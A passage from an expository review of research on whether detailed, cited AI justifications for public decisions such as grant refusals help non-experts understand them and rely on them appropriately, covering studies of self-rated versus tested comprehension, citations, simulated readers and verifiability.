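| Missing information, unprompted | What would you check before accepting this decision? | whether they have my income right | no mention of exceptions |
| Missing information, prompted | No exception to the limit applies to you: true, false or cannot tell? | true | wrong |

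She understood everything she was told and would get full marks if the test stopped after the fourth question, but she would still accept a refusal that is wrong.

One remedy is for the letter to state what it does not cover. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that listing every omission is impractical and would overwhelm people. They propose adding a second explanation chosen to correct the most likely misreading, but have not yet tested this with users. Their objection to listing omissions applies less to the grant letter, where one sentence about hardship would be enough.

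### Feeling and understanding

The applicant in the table is sure she has understood, and people often overrate their understanding in this way. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then write down how each one worked. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Chromik and colleagues found something similar for AI in 2021, when users without technical training felt they understood a model less well after being tested on it. Those users had seen explanations of individual predictions and, as Xuan and colleagues note, inferred from them how the model behaved in general.

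Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, propose measuring comprehension, confidence and contentment separately. Comprehension is the gap between what an explanation offers and what the reader takes from it, including knowing what the explanation lacks. Confidence is how certain readers are that they have understood. Contentment is how reliable and informative they find the explanation. In their example, a bank rejects a loan application because of the applicant's income. Readers judge a statement about the decision, rate their confidence in that judgement, and rate how easy the explanation was to interpret.

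The answer options for each statement include both "can't say" and "don't know". "Can't say" is correct when the explanation does not settle the matter, while "don't know" means the reader did not understand. A single "not sure" option would group the most careful readers with the most confused ones. The paper proposes a study and reports no results, but the experiment with 200 people, which shares most of its authors, carried out much of the proposed study.

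*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports a healthcare experiment that measured how well people felt they understood, how well they understood when tested, and how much trust they had. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read about fictitious patients. For each patient, they saw a computer-generated estimate of the risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach, and how much factors such as age and smoking had contributed to it.

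The contributions came from one of two methods. The simpler method calculates how much the predicted risk would change if one factor returned to a healthy baseline. The other, called SHAP, averages such changes over many combinations of the remaining factors. Participants saw SHAP results as charts and results from the simpler method as either charts or text.

Both groups felt they understood the simpler method better, particularly as text. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.6 for the text and 5.6 for the SHAP charts, and the students rated theirs at 6.7 and 6.2. Both groups also trusted the simpler method more, though the public preferred its text to the SHAP charts and the students preferred its charts.

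Participants had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four options. The public did no better than chance (25%) with either method. The students did better than chance only with the simpler method, where the reported odds correspond to about 39% correct. There was no evidence that participants understood one method better than the other, despite the difference in ratings.

The previous page had given the correct meaning in similar words. One of the wrong options was that each percentage is a portion of the patient's predicted risk. This option cannot be right, because in the paper's example the predicted risk is 31.9% and the five factors that raise it total more than 110%, but a reader would have to add them up to notice.

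Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. When nearly everyone is close to guessing, the lack of a difference between two explanations is not strong evidence that they are equally clear. The ratings were also moderate, and someone who gives 6 out of 10 is not claiming to have understood everything. Still, an agency that had only the ratings might have concluded that switching to text had solved the problem.

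People may also mean different things when they say they understand. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI for *Information That Matters*. Half the interviews were about an algorithm designed to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work, to help counsellors at Austria's public employment agency decide what support to offer. The agency put it on hold in 2021 without ever using it on real cases. The other half were about a wristband that detects falls. Participants could ask questions for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system.

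Before asking any questions, only four of the 24 participants said they did not understand the system well. When asked to explain her rating, a personnel counsellor described what the algorithm was for and said she would still need to know how it was built. Others justified a high rating by talking about the labour market or the consequences of digitisation. Because participants interpreted "understanding" differently, an average of their ratings does not measure one thing.

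After half an hour of explanations, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Her lower rating may well have been more accurate, as lower ratings were for people who tried to explain how a zip works. Nine participants became more confident in their vote, but this did not seem to depend on whether they felt they understood the system better. Several said they had not understood everything relevant but could not name what was missing, which suggests that many applicants would also find the open question in the table difficult.

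Self-ratings can also understate comprehension. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment on university admissions in which showing people how the algorithm worked improved their test scores but did not make them feel they understood it better, possibly because there was too much information. An agency that relied on ratings would have rejected an explanation that improved comprehension. Neither ratings nor test scores measure whether people who understand a justification also make better decisions.

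### Readers simulated by a language model

Instead of recruiting people, which takes time, an agency could have a language model rate a letter's clarity or answer the test questions as, say, a 75-year-old applicant who left school at 15. Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can replace people in such studies, because each setting in which people use an explanation is too particular. They offer this as a judgement, without comparing models with people, and models have improved considerably since 2024.

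More recent results also give reason for caution. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's assessments of written legal answers often differed from those of the official examiners. The models that judged correctness in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) also failed to identify which explanations would help the person denied. But the first study compared a model's judgments with those of experts, and the second compared models' judgments with what the rules would do, so neither shows how well a model predicts what ordinary readers will understand.

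A simulated reader has to make the same mistakes as people, which is hard for a model that reads well. In the healthcare experiment, a current model would probably match the percentages to the definition on the previous page, so its score would suggest that the explanation was clear. In the grant case, a model may guess that there is a hardship exception because its training data includes many regulations with one. Telling it to answer as an inexperienced applicant may change the tone of its answers more than the knowledge they draw on.

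A model could still be useful for comparing drafts if it ranks them as people do. Suppose people answer 55% of the questions correctly with one draft and 70% with another, while a model scores 95% and 97%. The model ranks the drafts correctly, but its score would badly mislead anyone who took it as the share of applicants who will understand the letter. To check whether the model's rankings are generally right, the agency needs results from real applicants for perhaps a dozen letters. It should also check whether the model and the applicants tend to get the same questions wrong. A supplier of simulated comprehension scores should be able to show such a comparison for readers like the agency's own.

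### Which non-experts

"Non-expert" can mean someone who does not know about AI or someone who does not know the law. Schmude and colleagues interviewed job-seekers and the counsellors who advise them, and both groups knew little about AI. But a counsellor who reads a refusal knows which rules usually matter, and the job-seeker probably does not. If a grant letter were tested on officials from another department, they would have a similar advantage over applicants, because they are used to official language and know that regulations have exceptions.

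Online panels are the easiest source of participants, but their members differ from the people who receive decision letters. In Xuan and colleagues' sample, 64% had at least a bachelor's degree, only 17 of the 200 were 65 or older, and more than a third had already taken part in similar studies. Many applicants for a ramp or a level-access shower are older, and some are ill or have a relative who handles their paperwork. Rago and colleagues recruited members of the public through the same online platform and did not record their age or education.

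Reaching people who are directly affected takes more effort. Schmude and colleagues found job-seekers with the help of a local employment agency, but none of the geriatric care institutions they contacted wanted to take part. They recruited older people at an apartment complex known for its quality of living, whose residents may be better off than most people who need care. A grant office has an advantage because it can invite recent applicants and pay them for their time.

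Participants also need to take the test in the language their letter will be in. Schmude and colleagues held their interviews in German, while the two experiments on health predictions were in English. A good result in one language is weak evidence that people will understand a translation, where a legal term may have no everyday equivalent. The sample also needs to include people who will read the letter in a second language. Small and colleagues plan to record participants' English proficiency, numeracy and familiarity with technology to see who is struggling. Without such a breakdown, an average of 80% could mean that fluent readers, four fifths of the sample, score 90% while everyone else scores 40%.

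Comprehension tests should also allow a realistic amount of time. Xuan and colleagues' participants took 13 minutes on average for four explanations and all the questions, with nothing else to do. An official with forty files waiting has less time for each, so a test for officials should limit the time to what they have on an ordinary day. Applicants can reread the letter at home and show it to someone they trust. Several of Schmude and colleagues' participants wanted to know what others, including their families, thought of the system. A test taken alone may therefore underestimate what an applicant with a well-informed relative will find out, but it is closer to the situation of someone who has nobody to ask.

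## Do detail and citations lead people to rely on AI appropriately?

Using explanation scores to measure trust assumes that a more complete justification gives readers what they need to check a recommendation. If so, people who see reasons and sources should reject more wrong recommendations than people who see only the recommendation, without rejecting more right ones. Several recent experiments have tested a similar prediction. All of them recruited members of the public, and most used questions with a known answer.

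Earlier research was discouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it found that the person and the AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The same paper cites another meta-analysis in which AI recommendations improved people's performance, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Much of this research used specialised classifiers, whose explanations were often charts or highlighted words. Language models produce prose arguments for their answers and can cite sources, so the older results may not apply to them.

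### Explanations and sources tested separately

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a response from "Theta", an invented AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but participants weren't told this.

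Each explanation was a single paragraph of detail supporting the answer. The explanations did not necessarily describe how a model had reached the answer, so they resemble the justifications in public decisions.

| Theta's response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Rating of justification when right (1–7) | Rating of justification when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
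| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Adding an explanation to the bare answer made people follow right answers 11 points more often and wrong answers almost 5 points more often. Kim and colleagues did not test the increase for wrong answers separately, and they report no significant difference between the two increases. Adding sources instead of an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these two effects was significant.

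Yang and colleagues count a justification as complete when it has both reasons and sources. Compared with the answer alone, adding a complete justification raised the share of right answers people followed by 12.7 percentage points. People rejected 23.1% of wrong answers with the complete justification and 21.8% with the answer alone, a difference of only 1.3 points. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but almost entirely because they accepted more of the right ones.

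People followed bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers were often the more plausible ones. Accepting answers at random from a system that is right half the time would give 50% correct. Participants got 44.5% correct with bare answers, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both.

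Most agencies would not buy a system that is right half the time. If the system were right in 80% of cases and people still followed right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would decide correctly 68.5% of the time with the full version, 66.0% with explanations alone, 65.1% with sources alone and 58.1% with bare answers. Compared with sources alone, the full version would lead people to accept about 5.2 more right answers and 1.7 more wrong ones per hundred. It would be the worse choice of the two if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These projections may not hold, because people may treat a more accurate system differently.

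The ratings in the table show how strongly participants agreed that the response "offers good justification for its answer". Explanations and sources both raised these ratings, but explanations increased agreement with wrong answers while sources reduced it. Among wrong answers, those with only an explanation were rated highest and followed most. An agency that used such ratings to choose between explanations and sources would therefore pick the version that led to more over-reliance. Explanations without sources also got practically the same ratings whether the answer was right or wrong.

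Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if the answer came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one. The figures were similar when Theta was right. People who feel that a text has answered their question may stop looking for what it omits, such as the hardship exception in the grant case.

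### Who opened the sources

Participants clicked on a source in only 25.8% of the responses that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. They spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when sources were present but not clicked and 19.5% when there were none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Taking the figures at face value, slightly more than half of the improvement on wrong answers came from the quarter of cases in which participants clicked. The rest is harder to explain, because those participants had seen only the web addresses.

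Even after clicking on a source, people followed 63% of the wrong answers. The sources, which the researchers had reviewed beforehand, were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Citations with the faults that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools would presumably help less and could make a wrong answer look better supported.

In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call, and they clicked on sources much more often, at a rate of 63.8%. Kim and colleagues note that people may behave differently in such a setting. An agency that watches its officials during a trial may therefore see them check sources more often than they will later.

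Some readers noticed errors without opening anything. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which is about half. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. But if readers do use contradictions as a warning, a developer who makes the explanations more consistent without making the recommendations more accurate will remove that warning.

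### Citations and length as signs of quality

Citations may also raise trust among people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got citations to pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see the web address only by hovering over it. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

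Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation number counted as checking, even if the participant did not open the page. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than people who saw one (24 of 96), though it is also easier to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident.

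According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the analysis supports this less clearly. In the regression, citations add 0.394 to the trust rating and random ones subtract 0.268 from that, so answers with random citations are rated 0.126 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues do not test whether this difference is significant. They directly compare only answers without citations, which averaged 7.73, and answers with random citations that the participant had checked, which averaged 7.55. That difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The comparison also cannot show how random citations affect people who don't check them, because participants who checked tended to give lower ratings in general.

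The lower ratings for random citations are also puzzling, because participants could tell that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over its number. If the whole effect came from the tenth of answers that people checked, the ratings for those answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.268. An average of 7.55 is much too high for that. Part of the effect may therefore come from differences between the groups of participants. The regression also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

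The experiment is reasonable evidence that citations raise trust slightly, even though few people look at them. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them, so the results can't be used to judge reliance.

Length can have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's explanation for its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one experiment, which used three lengths of explanation and three levels of expressed certainty, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Developers have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but the effect may well persist, especially among readers who can't judge the content themselves.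 Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, just as most applicants lack expertise in grant law.

A completeness score tends to reward length, because covering every item on a list takes space. In this experiment, changing the wording helped more than adding detail. Steyvers and colleagues matched the language of the explanations to the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that less probable answers were worded with more doubt. This made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a grant refusal, the equivalent would be a sentence saying that the system's assessment of the household's income is uncertain, which would add nothing to a completeness score unless the list included it.

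### Evidence on the same screen

In the experiments with links, most people did not look at the sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) instead put the source texts on the same screen. Its 208 participants, who were not professional fact-checkers, each assessed eight claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict of true or false on each claim, with its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

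The researchers split participants into three groups. One got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
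| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones by 37 to 39 percentage points in all three groups, a much larger gap than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The small differences between groups were not significant, so the explanations, which referred to specific passages in the evidence, had no measurable effect on how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones.

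Fewer participants opened all the documents when they were given an explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with one document, often seemed sufficient. Reading less did not lead to noticeably more errors in this experiment, but it might if the decisive passage is in a document the reader doesn't open. The evidence documents were also short, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find it harder to detect evidence taken out of context when documents are longer or more complex.

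Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without it, or whether it explains the large gap. The task also made it easy to reject a verdict, because people who doubted it could ask for more research instead of committing to the opposite answer, whereas an official usually has to decide the case. The researchers had added the option to ask for more research, along with the time limit, because people in a pilot study had concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI.

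The researchers also withheld the names of the sources and told participants to regard all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge a document's credibility by its language or format, and most often by whether it contained statistics. One wrote that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually persuaded them to side with the AI, although they could not know who had published the numbers. A precise income figure in a refusal may look reliable for the same reason.

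### Explanations for a judgement about price

It is harder to check whether a price is reasonable than to check a fact. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. The listings included photographs and specifications. An AI system that was right in 75% of cases gave participants recommendations, and half of them also saw explanations for the recommendations.

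Participants followed 74.6% of the right recommendations with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong recommendations at about the same rate (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without), but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect because only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. A rough conversion of the confidence interval puts the override rate with explanations between about 32% and 44%, so explanations may have made participants somewhat better or somewhat worse at catching errors.

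The experiment also tested another kind of detail by showing half of the participants two additional assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. When the two agreed, participants who saw them followed correct recommendations more often than those who did not (80.0% against 70.8%), but overrode wrong ones less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Agreement did not make a recommendation more likely to be correct, because the researchers had selected the listings so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

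Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. Two citations in a grant refusal can likewise look independent when they aren't. If the agency copied its income record from a tax statement that contains an error, citing both makes the refusal look better supported than it is.

### Explanations as aids to checking

A defender of detailed justifications could reply that most of these experiments added the wrong kind of detail. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the recommendation. An account of how the system reached its answer may help people find faults in the system, but it rarely shows whether the answer is right in this case. Fok and Weld even consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to the quality of decisions.

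They illustrate the argument with a maze. An AI system claims that the maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze themselves, trust the system blindly or ignore it. If the system highlights the path, they can trace it in a few seconds and only have to solve the maze themselves if the path runs through a wall. A person can then do better with the system than either would alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person on average.

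Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation enabled people to check the AI's answer. In 24 it did not, and in 21 of these the person and the AI together failed to outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did outperform it, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In all five results where the explanation enabled checking, the two together outperformed either alone. However, deciding whether an explanation enables checking takes judgement, and Fok and Weld made these judgements about results that were already published, which may have made the pattern neater than it would be in new experiments.

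In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to engage with a task by weighing the effort against the benefit. Those who engage either do the task themselves or check the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation, while those who don't engage accept the answer. On this view, an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easier, but not if working through it takes as much effort as the task itself.

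A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let *q* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c

Suppose that an official's system is wrong in 20% of cases, that a check catches half of the errors, and that a missed error takes an hour to fix later. The official should spend up to six minutes on the check. If the error rate falls to 5%, the limit falls to a minute and a half. Officials therefore have less reason to check an improved system, unless its justifications also become quicker to verify. The calculation counts only the official's time, and a missed error usually does much more harm to the applicant.

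Most of the results above fit this account. In the used-car experiment, the explanations gave participants no new evidence about the car and no way to verify a price, and they had no detectable effect on whether participants caught errors. The sources that Kim and colleagues provided contained what people needed to check the answers, and they reduced over-reliance. The results for self-contradicting explanations also fit, because readers could compare the figures without leaving the page. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people rarely checked, even though checking took very little effort. They had almost nothing to gain from it, because a web address reveals little about whether an answer is right and they lost nothing by trusting a wrong one.

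The effort of opening a source may explain why people read so much more of the evidence when it was on the same screen. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different tasks and instructions. A better test would give everyone the same task, with the source texts on the screen for half of the participants and behind links for the other half.

Kim and colleagues, however, found that people given sources followed more wrong answers when they also got an explanation (76.9% against 68.2%), even though the sources were just as easy to open. A convincing explanation may make readers think an error is less likely, so checking seems less worthwhile. Participants clicked on sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. If convincing explanations do have this effect, detail gives readers more to check but makes them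 less inclined to check it.

The account suggests that agencies measure how long an official takes to confirm each statement. Completeness scores do not include this. A justification that cites "Article 5" scores the same whether the official can read the article beside the citation or has to search for it in another program. Citation recall and precision are also the same in both cases, because the assessor opens every source however long it takes.

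### Which errors a check can find

Tracing a highlighted path through a maze is enough to confirm that the maze can be solved. But as Fok and Weld point out, if the highlighted path runs through a wall, another path may still exist. Some answers are therefore much easier to verify than others, which matters for public decisions.

A recommendation to approve a grant is like the claim that a path exists. The justification can list the conditions the applicant meets, and the official can check them one by one. A recommendation to refuse is closer to the claim that no path exists, because it is right only if no provision entitles the applicant to the grant. In the home-adaptation case, the official can quickly confirm the income and the limit, but the applicant could still qualify under Article 9.

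The comparison with a maze isn't perfect, because an approval can also be wrong if it overlooks a rule, such as one that excludes people who have already had a grant for the same home. But a refusal on one ground normally depends more on there being no exceptions, and a list of correct citations does nothing to show that there are none.

Citing Articles 4 and 5 lowers *c*, the effort of checking, but *d* is practically zero for this error. Opening the sources may even make the official more confident in the refusal, because they support everything the refusal states. None of the experiments tested this situation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened the sources could find information that contradicted a wrong answer.

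Requiring every refusal to state why no exception applies would make this error easier to find, but the experiments suggest that this would help only if the official compares the statement with the file. Otherwise, a list of dismissed exceptions might make the refusal more convincing, as explanations did for wrong answers in the quiz. An agency could check this by adding such a list to some of its test cases and comparing how often officials accept wrongful refusals with and without it.

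### Decisions without a known answer

To count how often people follow wrong recommendations, researchers have to know which ones are wrong. Kim and colleagues used facts from reference books for children, and Warren and colleagues used claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. For the used cars, three independent experts decided whether each price was reasonable.

Some parts of a public decision have answers that can be checked, such as whether an income is above a limit or an application arrived on time. Others require judgement, and two competent planning officers can disagree about whether a loft conversion would harm the character of a street. The AI's justification may cite the right policy and describe the roof accurately, but an officer can verify both and still not know whether the recommendation is right.

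Fok and Weld accept that some problems may have no verifiable answer, and they describe verifiability as a spectrum that depends on the task, the explanation and the person. Their account gives little reason to expect detailed justifications to help with the decisions that are hardest to verify. Of the tasks described here, judging a car's price is probably the hardest to verify. In the experiment on that task, explanations led people to follow more recommendations without measurably helping them catch the wrong ones. A single experiment with car buyers is limited evidence about planning officers, who have training and colleagues to consult.

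Reliance on AI is also harder to test for such decisions. An agency could ask several experienced officials to decide each test case independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and treat their decision as correct if they all agree. It could then mark the AI's recommendations in those cases as right or wrong. But this method excludes cases on which the officials disagree, where a persuasive justification may have the most influence.

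## Does understanding a justification lead to appropriate reliance?

The experiments on explanations and sources varied what people read and measured how often they followed the AI, but did not test what people understood. Using completeness and comprehension scores to measure trust also assumes that readers who understand a justification can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and that they act on that judgment.

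The claim that understanding a justification leads to appropriate reliance needs evidence that understanding helps people separate right advice from wrong. Evidence that it raises trust or reliance is not enough, because both can rise without any improvement in judgement.

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether understanding helps people notice errors. Let *u* be the share of officials who understand a justification. Let *n*₁ be the share of these officials who notice that a recommendation is wrong, *n*₀ the same share among officials who don't understand the justification, and *a* the share of those noticing an error who then reject the recommendation. Then

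wrong recommendations rejected = a × [u × n₁ + (1 − u) × n₀]

Suppose that *n*₁ is 30%, *n*₀ is 20% and *a* is 80%. If a clearer text raises *u* from 50% to 90%, officials reject 23.2% of wrong recommendations instead of 20%. A 40-point rise in comprehension therefore raises the rejection rate by only about three points. When the error is an omission, such as the missing hardship exception in the grant case, *n*₁ may be no higher than *n*₀, and a clearer text would then not help officials reject more wrong recommendations. If a clear but incomplete text reassures people, *n*₁ could even be lower than *n*₀, and better comprehension would then lead officials to reject fewer of them.

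### Understanding and trust

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a better explanation of an algorithm also makes people trust it. The algorithm sorted applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Of the 199 participants, 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. The other participants saw one of four explanations. Two of these included a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision, and two did not. Within each pair, one version let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while the other showed a fixed set of applicants.

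All participants then answered 12 quiz questions, such as which of two changes would most improve an applicant's chances. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. The interactive explanation with the chart raised this by 2.9, the interactive one without the chart by 2.3, and the fixed one with the chart by 1.3. The fixed explanation without the chart raised it by about half a correct answer, which could be due to chance.

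Trust averaged about 4.5 out of 7 in the control group, and no explanation changed it by more than a quarter of a point. The explanation that improved comprehension most changed trust by an estimated 0.05 points, but the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about half a point.

Cheng and colleagues go further in their abstract, reporting that people's level of comprehension did not affect their trust. The published regressions do not show this, because they relate trust to the explanation people saw, their education and their technical literacy, but not to their quiz scores. Participants were given no recommendations to accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure reliance.

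Participants' comments help explain the result. Some disliked the idea of a machine making such a decision, regardless of how it worked. One thought that an algorithm could not detect or consider exceptional situations. In the grant case, an applicant who distrusted the refusal for this reason would be right, even if she had not understood how the city assesses income.

A much smaller study, the undergraduate honours paper *Digital Contact Tracing* (Draper, 2025), looked at individual scores. It reports a June 2022 survey of 101 US adults about an app that warns people who have been near someone with COVID-19. Draper gave 46 of them an explanation of how the app protected their privacy, and then a short quiz.

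Of these 46 people, 39 (85%) said they possibly or definitely understood how the app protected their privacy. Only 29 (63%) scored above half on the quiz, and 10 (22%) got every question right. Those who got no answers right still rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for those who got four right.

Draper found no relationship between quiz scores and trust in the app (p = 0.46). Receiving the explanation made no visible difference either. Of the 46 people who received it, 16 said they would trust the app, compared with 18 of the 55 who did not receive it. In these two groups, 46% and 45% respectively would download the app voluntarily.

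This is weak evidence that comprehension and trust are unrelated. With 46 people, a study will often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.4, and Draper is wrong to suggest that the high p-values make a different result unlikely in a larger sample. It is also unclear whether the quiz scores include a question that asked people to put seven steps in order. Most people in a pilot got this question wrong, and Draper doubted that their mistakes showed a lack of understanding. If the scores do include it, the 22% figure may understate comprehension. And deciding whether to install an app is very different from deciding a grant application. The survey is more useful as another example of the gap between feeling one understands and passing a test.

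Understanding a system should raise trust if the system is good and lower it if the system is bad, so even solid evidence that comprehension leaves trust unchanged would not count against comprehension. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. An agency that treated higher trust as a sign of a better explanation would have chosen the misleading ones.

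### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both comprehension and behaviour. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some saw a "clear" model that showed its calculation, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. Others saw a "black box" that showed only the prediction. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment.

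In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people with a model went through three steps for each apartment:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its actual prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The first step tests comprehension, and people who saw the clear model with two features did best at it.

Their better understanding did not help them use the model. For ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features. They should have followed it more closely, because the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

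The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because it added money for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. All the groups that had a model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model. Those who saw the clear models stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than those who saw the black boxes. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. Unfamiliarity with New York prices therefore does not explain the result.

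A grant system that applies the income limit without considering hardship makes a similar mistake. Someone who learns the rule "income above €28,000 means refusal" can predict every decision without ever asking when the rule should not apply.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The figures on display may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who accurately predicted the model's price had just written down a price close to its mistaken one, which may have pulled their own estimate towards it.

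The later experiments support the first reason. The fourth, with 800 participants, used only the two-feature models and did not ask people to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the clear model still corrected its mistakes less than those who saw the black box. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, this difference largely disappeared.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Those who saw a clear model were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. Making an estimate first may have led people to look at the apartment more carefully.

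These results compare groups, so they do not show that the individuals who understood the model best were the worst at catching its mistakes. Within each group, the opposite may be true. But an agency choosing between two designs needs the comparison between groups. The clear model with two features made people better at predicting the model's output, but without a warning, seeing such a model made them worse at correcting a large error. This is close to the pattern Baker and Kramer described for drug trials, in which a treatment improves the surrogate measure but worsens the true outcome.

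The evidence on mistakes comes from non-experts pricing very few apartments, and the explanations were equations. A paragraph about an applicant's income is easier to read than eight coefficients, so a short justification may cause less information overload.

### From prediction tasks to decisions

If people who can predict a system's outputs also made better decisions with its help, an agency could save money by testing only the predictions. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether testing predictions and testing decisions lead to the same conclusions. Both of their online experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time.

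In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw the recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. Each person who got explanations saw two kinds, one showing four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar and the other listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

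| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
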